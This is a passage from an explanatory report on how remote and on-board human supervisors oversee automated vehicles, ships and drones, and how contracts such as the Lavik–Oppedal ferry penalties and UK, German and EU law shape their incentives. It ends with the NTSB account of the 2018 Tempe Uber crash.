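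Remote operators may also watch several vehicles at once. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested this with 32 people who supervised simulated ships. The researchers varied five factors:

- whether the participant was a gamer or a navigator
- whether they had watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes
- whether they supervised one ship or three
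- whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to act
- whether they had a decision-support system

Each participant handled two emergencies. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

People performed worse when they supervised three ships instead of one, had less time, or had no decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance, and neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. With about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. It also had no on-board group, so it did not test the effect of shared fate. But it showed that remote supervisors can perform worse for reasons unrelated to their personal stake. If a company moved its supervisors ashore and gave each of them three ships instead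 of one, they could perform worse even if they cared as much as before.

Remote and on-board operators also have different people around them. A test driver may hear passengers complain about a hard stop. In a drone control room, colleagues come and go and telephones ring, and Hobbs reports that people sometimes gather around the pilot during an emergency. One remote pilot told him that it is clear who is in command on a crewed aircraft, but in a control room several people feel responsible. Having colleagues nearby could help a pilot who needs advice, or it could lead everyone to assume that someone else will act.

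All this makes a simple comparison of remote and on-board supervisors hard to interpret. Suppose that on-board supervisors catch 93% of failures and make 67 needless stops per 1,000 safe situations, like the sharp observer in the earlier table who acted on society's costs, while remote supervisors catch only 70% of failures. The remote supervisors may see just as well but demand stronger evidence before stopping because they have less to lose. They would then make only about 7 needless stops per 1,000 safe situations. Alternatively, they may be just as willing to stop but see less on their screens, and would still make 67. Researchers who count only missed failures cannot tell which explanation is right.

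Counting needless stops as well would help, but a stricter criterion for stopping could still have causes other than the operator's safety from injury. Hobbs describes a drone that was programmed to turn for home if it lost its radio link for longer than a set time. Brief interruptions kept triggering this and wasting fuel, so the pilot set the timer to just short of the length of the mission, which largely disabled the safety procedure. A pilot who felt unsafe might not have done this, but people also disable nuisance alarms when their own lives are at stake. A pilot on board never faces this choice, because controlling the aircraft from the cockpit doesn't require a radio link.

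### Does simulated motion make pilots more careful?

If remote pilots take more risks because they feel detached, a moving seat might make them more careful. Joslin writes that numerous studies have tested motion cueing, in which the control station reproduces some of the aircraft's movement, and that remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively with it. He attributes this to a sensation of shared fate. He does not name the studies, so the claim is hard to check.

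Hing and Oh (2009) were early advocates of a drone piloting system with motion cues, which they described in *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing*. They were responding to the many drone accidents caused by human error, and they intended the system for training and evaluating pilots. Those accidents are a good reason to give pilots better cues, but improving pilots' skill does not necessarily change the risks they are willing to take.

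*Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (Venrooij, Lächele and colleagues, 2014) tested how well people could keep a simulated aircraft hovering in place while gusts pushed it sideways. The researchers varied how strongly the participants' seats moved. With motion, people held the aircraft's position better and moved the control stick more. This doesn't contradict Joslin, because a pilot who feels a gust early can make many small corrections and avoid a large one. But the experiment measured handling skill, and no one had to choose between a quick, risky route and a slow, safe one.

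Motion also gives pilots information, which could explain gentler flying without any sense of shared fate. Pilots who see only numbers on a screen may turn harder than they intend because they can't feel how steep the turn is. Researchers could test this by showing some pilots the forces on a clear display and letting others feel them. If both groups flew equally gently, information would be the likelier explanation. Even if a moving seat did make pilots more cautious, it doesn't put them in danger, so the experiment would show the effect of feeling present, which may differ from the effect of being able to die.

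### Two judgements of the same road

Remote driving on public roads offers a closer comparison. The German company Vay runs a car-sharing service in Las Vegas with remotely driven cars. Its trainees drive from a station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver sits in the car and takes over if necessary. The safety driver supervises another person instead of software, and the trainee announces each manoeuvre beforehand so the safety driver knows what to expect.

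Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 14,291.65 km driven by 25 trainees, covering up to the first 800 km of each trainee's experience. All driving was in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. After excluding takeovers caused by technical faults or other road users' mistakes, they counted 183 in which the safety driver corrected a trainee's error, or one every 78 km.

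The table gives the three most common reasons, with counts and rates worked out from the published percentages and distances.

| Reason for takeover | Total | Trainees with under 200 km | Trainees with 200–800 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacted too late to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 49 (11.9 per 1,000 km) | 20 (2.0 per 1,000 km) |
| Leaving the lane | 41 | 34 (8.2 per 1,000 km) | 7 (0.7 per 1,000 km) |
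| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 35 | 27 (6.5 per 1,000 km) | 8 (0.8 per 1,000 km) |

Another 14 takeovers happened as a traffic light turned red, and the remaining 24 had other reasons.

Hans and Adamy's first category, "impatient", sounds like a motive, but they define it as failing to react in time. Most of these takeovers happened at under 6 miles an hour, often at junctions. The late braking looks even less like a lack of concern. In 25 of the 27 cases involving the newest trainees, the trainee saw the sign or light and called it out, but misjudged how to stop and did not brake adequately.

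Deliberate risk-taking is easier to suspect in some of the 14 cases involving changing traffic lights. Hans and Adamy conclude that the trainee made the wrong decision in 10 of them. Some of these trainees wanted to drive through the light, but others braked too hard, which does not suggest risk-taking.

Takeovers became much rarer over the first 400 km and then levelled off. The trainees' risk of injury did not change, so it cannot explain the improvement. Practice probably explains much of it, but the number of trainees contributing data also fell, from all 25 below 200 km to only 16 beyond 500 km. If weaker trainees were less likely to get that far, part of the improvement came from their absence.

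The takeovers do not test whether shared fate motivated the safety driver to brake, because risk of injury was only one of the differences between the safety driver and the trainee. The safety driver also saw the road directly, felt the car brake, could act without a delay and had the job of intervening. Any of these differences could make the safety driver brake when the trainee would not.

It is also unclear whether the safety driver was right to take over, since Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trainee's error would have led to danger. They also have no baseline from ordinary training, where instructors sometimes brake for learners sitting beside them. Without knowing how often a safety driver would take over from a trainee at the wheel of the same car, no one can tell how many of the 183 takeovers were due to distance.

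In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) graded the severity of safety drivers' takeovers from trainee remote drivers. At least 104 were graded minor, meaning that without the takeover other road users would have had to react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre, or the trainee would have committed a small traffic violation. The researchers saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases. Most takeovers therefore seem to have protected the safety driver from very little. Safety drivers may have intervened mainly because their instructions told them to correct mistakes, although a situation that looks minor on video may have felt worse in the car. Hans worked in Vay's operational safety department, which also supported the research, so the company had an interest in results that reflected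 well on its training.

A separate dataset of 2,644 km from 20 remote drivers contained 979 harsh accelerations, or one every 2.7 km, and 558 instances of harsh braking. The drivers' accounts suggest difficulty handling the car, rather than a tendency to drive aggressively when they cannot be hurt. In a survey of 19 drivers, 11 said braking was a challenge, mainly because they had little physical feedback and struggled to judge distance and speed. One experienced driver said it was easy to forget how quickly an electric car accelerates.

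Some of this driving took place with a safety driver on board and some with nobody in the car. In principle, comparing the two could show whether remote drivers take more care when another person is in danger, but Hans and Adamy combined the data. Even separate results would not be enough to show this, because the remote drivers accompanied by safety drivers were still in training, and their inexperience could also explain any difference.

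### When the vehicle looks like a game

Distance may also make a vehicle seem less real. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, asked 14 people who had operated or developed remotely controlled ground vehicles to try a prototype screen for assisting automated cars. The screen showed the car from behind and above, as many driving games do. Three participants worried that operators might treat the work as a game and forget that it required caution. One was an army officer who had driven uncrewed vehicles, and the other two had spent years developing automated or remotely operated ones. Tener and Lanir recommend making such screens as realistic as possible.

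This concern is a prediction, though a reasonable one from people who know the work. The participants clicked through still images of three traffic situations during a video call, which did not test how cautious they would be when operating a vehicle. In discussing how strongly live video holds an operator's attention, Tener and Lanir cite earlier research that describes remote drivers as constantly on high alert. A more realistic picture could therefore make operators more cautious but also make the work more tiring.

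A background in gaming does not seem to make people careless. In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) had 60 video game players, private pilots and professional pilots supervise a simulated cargo flight. Each made 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The gamers were less overconfident than the pilots. In all three groups, people felt more confident when they left a decision to the aircraft than when they intervened. That could discourage remote supervisors from intervening, regardless of what they stand to lose.

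People also became less accurate and less confident as the danger increased, possibly because the more dangerous decisions were harder. Fear is an unlikely explanation, since the danger was only simulated.

In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of distance. Twenty-four participants in Canada used handheld controllers to make a robot arm move a bottle 40 cm. Each person operated one robot in the same room and another about 10,000 km away in Japan, and watched both on a screen. A researcher with an emergency button stood beside each robot. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they had felt they might accidentally harm that researcher.

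The average rating was 3.46 for the robot in the room and 2.71 for the one in Japan. Participants also rated controlling the distant robot as slightly more like playing a video game. Both differences were in the direction that participants in Tener and Lanir's study feared, but neither was statistically significant. With 24 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so distance may still have a smaller effect.

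The two robots were different models, and the one in Japan responded with an average delay of about a second, so the conditions differed in more than distance. More importantly, participants received 15 Canadian dollars regardless of how they performed, and the researchers measured their feelings, not how carefully they moved the arm. Some participants took the robot seriously even from far away, including one who wrote that knowing it was real "instilled a sense of awe."

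### The case for distance

Supervisors might judge better when they are not in physical danger, because fear can make a person freeze or grab the wrong control. A remote pilot also has no personal reason to hurry home through bad weather, and no passengers sitting behind them complaining about a delay. Hobbs points out that companies could pass control of an aircraft between time zones so that fewer pilots work at night.

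Military experience suggests that these benefits are not guaranteed. Hobbs reports that a 2006 study by Thompson and colleagues found high levels of boredom, low mood and chronic fatigue among US Air Force pilots of the Predator drone, and identified the control station as a major cause of the boredom. A comfortable, unstimulating room can make it harder for tired people to stay awake, and removing windows and visitors to prevent distraction may make it harder still. Hobbs suggests letting pilots work standing up or using devices that monitor their alertness, like those in locomotive cabs. A remote supervisor who misses a failure may therefore be bored or exhausted rather than indifferent, in which case a better shift pattern might help more than a larger personal stake.

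Remote operators can still lose their jobs, face a court or have to live with having killed someone. It is hard to know how strongly drone crews feel these stakes. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* notes that almost two decades after the Predator's first armed mission, only a handful of airmen had told their stories publicly, three of them in books. So few accounts can show that some crew members care deeply about what happens on the ground, but not how common this is.

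Even a firm conclusion about drone crews might not apply to remote assistants at a robotaxi company. A drone crew may watch the same place for hours before deciding to use force. A remote assistant sees each street for only a few seconds and may never find out that an answer they gave the car was wrong, and people cannot feel guilty about harm they don't know they caused. The short time assistants spend on each scene may therefore affect their sense of guilt more than their distance from it does.

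Sharing the physical risk gives an on-board operator a reason to protect everyone in the vehicle, but it can also set the operator's interests against those of people outside it. If a car's brakes fail and the only way to avoid a pedestrian is to steer into a wall, a driver on board has a strong reason to hesitate, while a remote driver of an empty car has almost none.

### Trucks and pedestrians

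The same limit applies to ordinary driving, where a test driver is in much more physical danger from hitting a truck than from hitting a pedestrian. The driver in the Tempe crash was on board but in little physical danger, and the same would have been true of a driver who passed the stationary school bus in Austin.

One way to look for the effect of shared fate in companies' own records is to compare the failures that remote and on-board supervisors miss. Suppose on-board supervisors miss 10% of failures that could lead to a collision with a truck and 10% of those that could lead to a collision with a pedestrian. If remote supervisors miss 20% of the truck cases and 10% of the pedestrian cases, bodily danger is a plausible explanation, because hitting a truck is more dangerous to someone on board than hitting a pedestrian. If they miss 15% of the truck cases and 25% of the pedestrian cases,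 the video image is more likely to be the problem, since a pedestrian takes up much less of the screen than a truck.

The test is imperfect because bodily danger could reduce both kinds of miss. A driver who watches the road closely for fear of trucks will also notice more pedestrians. The prediction is therefore clearest when both supervisors have already seen the hazard and only have to decide whether to act. Companies would also need to record hazards that ended harmlessly to have enough cases to compare.

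### An experiment that would isolate the stakes

A better test would vary operators' location separately from what they personally stand to lose. Participants could supervise a real automated car on a closed track, where it would occasionally head toward a foam obstacle. Half would sit in a windowless cabin inside the car and half in a control room with seats that reproduced the car's motion. Everyone would have the same screens, stop button and delay.

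Within each location, half the participants would start with $100 and lose $50 for each of the first two collisions. The others would also start with $100 but lose nothing for collisions. Everyone would lose the same small amount for a needless stop, and the researchers would record both missed and needless interventions.

If the threat of losing money made both remote and on-board operators stop the car on weaker evidence, that would support the idea that personal stakes matter. If people in the car intervened more readily than remote operators even with no money at stake, being in the car would matter in its own right. Money might also have less effect in the car, because people there already have a reason to be careful. Researchers would need about 128 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of half a standard deviation, and about 500 to detect an equally large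 difference between the effects of money in the two locations. The larger sample may be one reason researchers have been slow to run such a study.

A limited search found no experiment of this kind, though one may exist. Capy and colleagues varied location but not personal loss, and the maze experiment described earlier varied pay but not location. *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerns three other influences on remote pilots.

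Even this experiment would have to leave out the danger that the shared-fate hypothesis depends on. Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to a serious crash, and people in the car would know that the obstacle was made of foam. If they behaved exactly like those in the control room, real danger might still affect their decisions. Varying the potential loss from $5 to $500 would at least show whether its effect keeps growing or soon levels off.

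## Contracts and laws that set the supervisor's stakes

Contracts and laws set the stakes for working supervisors, whereas in the experiments on pay, researchers chose the stakes and told participants what they were. Many of these contracts and laws apply first to the supervisor's employer. An unusually clear example is a Norwegian ferry contract that makes the operating company pay if people take over from the automation too often.

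### A ferry contract that charges for intervention

The Lavik–Oppedal ferries carry traffic on the E39 road across the Sognefjord in western Norway. Statens vegvesen, the national road authority, hired the ferry company Fjord1 to run the crossing from September 2026 to August 2034 with four new vessels. Fjord1 (2024) announced that the contract covers 23 functions that together would let the ferries run their timetable by themselves from 2027. Staff in a control centre on land will monitor the ferries and be able to steer them.

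The pressure to avoid human intervention began with the tender. Statens vegvesen's *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), which contains the tender rules, allots 60 points to price, 30 to automation and 10 to feasibility. Three quarters of the automation score depended on the authority's judgement of the system, including how little human intervention it needed, how robust it seemed and how well staff could monitor and steer the ferries from land. Bidders therefore gained points for building a good way to take over as well as for rarely needing it. The last quarter depended on which functions a bidder promised to have working on each ferry, and by which year.

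This scoring rewarded ambitious promises. A bid 10% more expensive than the cheapest lost 6 points. A bid that scored twice as well as an equally feasible rival on every part of automation could cost 25% more and still tie. A company could therefore win by promising more than it was sure to deliver, but it would face sanctions if it broke the promise.

*Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* (roughly, "Will the captain step in when a self-driving ferry fails?"), an opinion piece in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, describes the targets Fjord1 must meet. From 2027, the company must run at least 10% of departures, and five consecutive days, without anyone intervening. By 2034, the targets rise to 80% of departures and 20 consecutive days. If Fjord1 falls too far short, it loses NOK 12 million, and this deduction grows every year. The deductions could total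 NOK 240 million, more than twice the NOK 100 million in equity that the authority required bidders to have. Fjord1 cannot recover the money by carrying more cars, because the authority keeps the ticket revenue and pays the company a fixed fee.

The tender rules do not define "intervention". They refer to a contract clause for the sanctions and list a separate annex containing the sanction model. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, published in April 2026 by the Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster, reports that the company must log all manual overrides. It mentions no exemption for emergencies, and it is unclear whether one exists.

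The definition matters because the authority wants to automate much more than steering. The tender rules list 23 functions, including docking, dropping the anchor, counting passengers, lighting and heating, as well as emergency tasks such as firefighting and evacuating passengers. On the broadest reading, a crew member who turns up the heating by hand has intervened. A sensible sanction model would exempt a captain who takes over because of a fire, but it would also have to address less obvious cases, such as a captain who slows down because a kayak might cross the ferry's path.

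According to Workboat365, a trade publication, Fjord1 will introduce automatic crossing and docking in 2027 but autonomous navigation only in 2028. If that is still the plan, people will have to do some of the navigating in 2027, when the first target already applies, so a departure "without intervention" probably means something narrower that year than it will later.

Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* reported that the shipyard had delivered all four ferries, and Ferry Shipping News' *The Construction of the Autonomous Fjord1 Ferries Has Started* (2024) places the control centre in Florø. The contract period began only on 1 September 2026, and the targets don't apply until 2027, so nobody has yet supervised these ferries with a deduction at stake.

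### What a run of clean days demands

The two targets discourage intervention to very different degrees, although they sound alike. As a made-up example, if the ferries make 40 departures a day and one in 1,000 needs a person to step in, then crews need to step in about 15 times a year. The 80% target allows interventions on 2,920 departures a year, or eight a day, so crews could intervene about 200 times as often as necessary and still meet it.

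The target for consecutive days, by contrast, allows no interventions. The chance that a five-day run of 200 departures needs none is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. For a 20-day run of 800 departures, it is about 45%.

The reported terms don't specify how often a company must achieve a clean run. The table assumes once a year, which lets the company try again after a failure. The table also includes crews that sometimes take over when they don't need to.

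| Departures with an intervention | A given 5-day run is clean | A given 20-day run is clean | At least one clean 20-day run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 37% | 2% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 0.03% | 4% |

In the first row, crews intervene only when they must. In the last row, they also take over needlessly on nine departures in 1,000. These crews are far less cautious than the ideal supervisor in the earlier example, but they would almost certainly keep the company from achieving its 20-day run. The five-day target for 2027 is much easier. Even crews that intervene on one departure in 100 would meet it in only about three weeks on average.

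The cost of a single override also changes from day to day. Suppose the company still needs a 20-day run, has time for only one more attempt this year, and would lose NOK 12 million if that attempt failed. On the first morning, the run has a 45% chance of succeeding, so an override costs 45% of NOK 12 million, or about NOK 5.4 million. The cost rises to about NOK 8.0 million after ten clean days and about NOK 11.5 million on the last morning.

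Earlier in the year, the same override does the company little harm, because it has time to start the run again. Once the company has completed its run, overrides don't affect this target until the next year. After the first override on any day, that day can no longer count toward the run, so the crew can take over as often as they like until midnight without further affecting the target.

None of this depends on how dangerous the situation is. If hitting the quay would cost the company NOK 50 million, an override on the last morning of the run saves the company money on average only if the chance of a collision is above 23%. The next day, with the run complete, an override would be worthwhile even if that chance were small. In the threshold model, this means the intervention charge, k, depends on the date.

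### The objection and the case for the targets

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who studies maritime safety at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and Ole Andreas Alsos, who runs the university's Shore Control Lab, object to the penalties. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster, both expect crews to act when the danger is clear but worry about ambiguous situations, where Aalberg thinks the sanctions may make people slower to take control. The piece in Teknisk Ukeblad makes the same argument and gives reasons someone might want to take over, including a system failure, distrust of the machine and a vague feeling that something is wrong.

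An intervention charge should do the most harm when the supervisor has only a vague feeling that something is wrong. A captain who is 95% sure that the ferry will hit the quay will take over almost whatever the charge. One who puts the chance at 5% might take over if it cost nothing but wait if it cost the company millions, and a few seconds later it may be too late to stop the ferry.

Alsos also warns that people who do not regularly practise manual control get worse at it. The written targets do leave room for practice. In the example above, crews could steer by hand on eight departures a day even in 2034, and a captain would not forget much in 20 days. But unless the contract exempts practice, a session would break a run of clean days, so the company would have to schedule practice around its runs. The greater danger is that Fjord1 will aim well above 80% to leave itself a margin, or that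 captains will practise only in calm weather and then have to take over in a storm.

Aalberg points out that accidents are particularly likely when control passes from automation to a person. This is a good reason for training, but it also gives some support to the authority, because a needless takeover adds risk. A captain who grabs the controls a few metres from the quay, without a clear idea of what the automation is doing, could cause the accident they are trying to prevent. More interventions are therefore not always better, and a contract that simply rewarded them would also be a mistake.

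The road authority also has reasons for its targets. Statens vegvesen's *Dialogkonferanse om digitalisering og automatisering av driften av riksveiferjesambandet Lavik-Oppedal* (2021), an invitation to an industry conference, lists the hoped-for benefits as better service for travellers, more safety, lower emissions and cheaper operation. The authority later said the requirements could spur new technology. Dag Hole, who heads its ferry department, said in Fjord1's announcement that the authority has a tradition of using its purchasing power to speed up change, as it had done with zero-emission ferries.

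Without targets, the automation might go unused. A company with a fixed fee has little reason to let a new system dock the ferry if an experienced captain can do it reliably by hand. The captain may also have no reason to use the system, and may distrust it. But engineers need long periods of uninterrupted operation to learn where the system fails, and they learn less if a captain takes over before every difficult docking. The opinion piece in Teknisk Ukeblad concedes that the authority probably wanted to push companies to offer good enough technology, which it calls understandable.

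Fjord1 accepted the terms willingly. Its chief executive, Dagfinn Neteland, spoke of prestige and high expectations when the company signed, and Workboat365 reported that winning the contract had been very important to Fjord1. These statements, like the authority's, predate the objection and do not address it.

The dispute arises partly because the authority uses the number of interventions both to judge how good the technology is and to decide what to charge the company. The charge gives the company a reason to reduce that number by any means, including by making crews more hesitant to intervene. California's regulators had a similar problem with their old disengagement reports and stopped using them, although they never fined anyone for a disengagement.

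Exempting justified interventions would not fully solve this problem. If a ferry heads for the quay and the captain prevents a collision, the intervention was justified, but it also shows that the technology failed. An authority that ignored it would overrate the system. The authority could count such interventions when it assesses the system but not when it calculates the deduction. Reviewers could replay the sensor data from a sample of interventions to estimate what the ferry would have done without them. Fjord1 would then have no reason to discourage a captain who is in doubt from intervening. But it would have a reason to describe as many interventions as possible as justified, so the reviewers would have to be independent.

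### Whether crews feel a penalty on the company

The deduction comes out of Fjord1's fee, and the published terms include no deduction from the pay of captains or control-room operators. A captain on a fixed wage could override the system every day and earn the same. The crew may still feel pressure from the penalty, depending on how the company uses the log. Managers can pass that pressure on by calling a captain after every override, even without mentioning money, or largely shield the crew from it by never showing them how the run is going.

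The tender rules also require bidders to hold a safety management certificate. The international code behind such certificates, the ISM Code, requires shipping companies to give the captain overriding authority to make decisions about safety. Fjord1 therefore could not lawfully forbid a captain to take over in danger. But a captain may still hesitate to take over if doing so could cost the employer millions.

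Existing ferry contracts offer some evidence that such pressure reaches crews. These contracts set requirements for punctuality and emissions, and Aalberg told Ocean Autonomy Cluster that the requirements can affect decisions on board, such as whether to speed up slightly to keep to the timetable. The opinion piece in Teknisk Ukeblad attributes this finding to its writers' earlier research. It adds that crews put a lot of time and ingenuity into saving fuel, which suggests they adopt the contracts' goals as well as feeling pressure from them.

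This is the most relevant evidence available, but neither account gives the number of crews or the size of the effect. Running late also differs from overriding the automation, because passengers complain directly to the crew about delays but not about a captain docking by hand. Captains would therefore have a reason to hurry even if the contract did not mention punctuality.

NTNU's *Why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* describes a larger study, in which Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik analysed open-ended answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Many wanted people to be able to override the automation, and Aalberg was surprised by how many worried about losing their own skills. One wrote that crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm for everything. People who distrust automation this much may readily take control from it, whatever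 their employer has to pay. But Aalberg and Kongsvik did not ask how they would respond to a penalty, and their survey answers may not match what they do on the bridge.

From 2027, Fjord1's log could provide some evidence of how a captain on day 19 of a clean run reacts to an odd movement near the quay, which the contract cannot show. If takeovers became rarer toward the end of a run and more frequent just after it, in similar weather and traffic, the crews would seem to be responding to the target. The log would also need to record near misses, because takeovers could become rarer if the company scheduled its runs for the calmest weeks.

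### British law and the person who is watching

The ferry contract charges a company for interventions. The law usually imposes liability for the opposite mistake, when a supervisor fails to prevent an accident, and it has to divide that liability between the supervisor and the company.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A test driver who watches the road with a hand near the wheel is therefore not protected by the Act. Legally, they are still driving and answer for a crash much as any other driver would.

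A company can avoid this arrangement only by showing that its car is safe without such a person. The authorities may then authorise the car as self-driving, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity becomes responsible for how the car drives. Someone may still have to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over when the car signals them to. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

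The user-in-charge loses this protection if the car asks them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. From then on, the law treats them as the driver. So they have a strong reason to stay awake and sober and to respond to the request, but little legal reason to look for danger before it comes.

The Act may even discourage an early takeover. A user-in-charge who sees something odd has no criminal liability for the car's driving if they leave the automation on, but if they take the wheel they become the driver and are responsible for what happens next. A court would compare their driving with that of a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances, which should protect someone who makes a reasonable attempt to avoid a crash. But a nervous user who knows the rule might still wait for the alarm. This drawback may be acceptable if the car really is safe by itself, because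 the user, unlike the test driver, has been told that they need not watch.

If a car needs nobody in the driver's seat, a licensed operating company must oversee the journey. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its licence if it breaches the licence conditions. A company that withholds safety information from the regulator, or gives it false information, commits an offence, and its managers can also be prosecuted. This gives companies a reason to admit problems early. An employee who only responds to a car's requests for guidance is not its driver, but the ordinary criminal law still applies to them.

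People injured by a car that was driving itself do not have to wait for a court to decide who was responsible. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government announced in 2025 that it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Claims about its effect on users are therefore predictions based on its text.

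The Act does not settle how to treat remote drivers. In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that remote drivers be responsible for their own driving in the same way as a driver in the car, but not for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company would face penalties for those problems and, in serious cases, prosecution. The commission also wanted victims to receive compensation without having to prove that anyone was at fault.

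This division of responsibility follows what each party can do. A remote driver can look carefully and slow down, but cannot buy a second network connection. The division also gives the driver a good reason to report every equipment fault, because a record of faults would help their defence. Some cases would still be hard to decide. If the picture freezes for half a second at a junction, the company is responsible for the freeze, but the driver may have chosen to enter the junction after two earlier freezes. A company that wanted to shift the blame could give drivers the right to stop whenever the picture was poor and then complain when they used it.

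### Germany's two kinds of remote supervisor

A German regulation that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial period. Companies need official approval and must meet requirements for their equipment, connection and staff. The remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver and has a driver's duties.

Under general German traffic law, the vehicle's keeper, which would usually be the company, must compensate victims even if nobody was at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, so a driver seldom has to pay a victim personally. German labour courts also limit what an employer can recover from an employee who causes damage at work. An employee usually pays nothing for slight negligence and part of the damage for ordinary negligence, but may have to pay all of it for gross negligence.

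The main personal risks for a remote driver are fines, losing their licence, and prosecution if someone is hurt. These penalties apply to bad driving, but not to a needless stop unless it endangers or obstructs other traffic. The law therefore encourages remote drivers to be careful, but the company may give them a reason to hurry because it loses money when a car stands still.

A German law of 2021 requires vehicles that drive themselves to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle suggests and must switch off the automation when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously and is not its driver. An injured person who sues the supervisor has to prove that the supervisor was at fault, whereas a driver who is sued has to prove that they were not. The vehicle's keeper pays damages regardless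 of fault and must also insure the supervisor.

The same employee could steer remotely and act as technical supervisor on the same day, with different legal stakes in each job. While steering, they answer for missing a pedestrian they should have seen. As technical supervisor, they answer mainly for how they respond to the vehicle's requests, so missing a pedestrian that the software also missed would probably not be their fault. This is fair, because a person without a duty to watch cannot catch every failure. But it means that a company cannot rely on the technical supervisor to notice what the software misses. The company has to find such failures another way, and strict liability gives it a reason to do so.

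### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its duties almost entirely on organisations. It applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Either organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

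These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment have their own EU rules. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to them, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

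The Act creates no separate penalty for an employee who oversees a system badly. An employer may discipline a recruiter who approves an AI's unfair ranking without reading it, but the recruiter has not broken the Act. The employer is accountable for choosing and training a suitable person, so it has a reason to invest in training and keep records. This fits the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which a warning about errors worked better than a reminder of responsibility.

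However, neither article mentions how the overseer is paid or assessed. An employer could give the recruiter the authority to overrule the ranking, train them well, and then rate them poorly for working more slowly than colleagues who accept it. A regulator might decide that the recruiter then lacks real authority, but no court will have ruled on this before the duties apply. Until one does, an employer can reasonably believe that a training certificate and a working stop button are enough to comply.

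The AI Act also does not specify who must compensate a person harmed by a mistake. Under new EU product liability rules, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not negligent. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They give manufacturers a reason to make failures rarer. But according to the contracting paradox, rarer failures make it harder to keep the overseer looking for them, which remains the employer's job.

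## Investigations of accidents and errors

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct a supervisor's behaviour second by second from video, phone records and vehicle data. US investigators did this for the test driver in the 2018 Tempe crash, and they are still examining a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin in 2026. Japanese investigators studied the driver of a commuter train that derailed at Amagasaki in 2005. He was not supervising automation, but his case is useful for comparison because both his life and his standing with his employer were at stake.

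### The last drive in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

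Even then, the software did not brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, to reduce false alarms and let the driver take control. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

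The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. With Volvo's system off, Uber relied on Vasquez to intervene in the situations where its own software would not brake hard.

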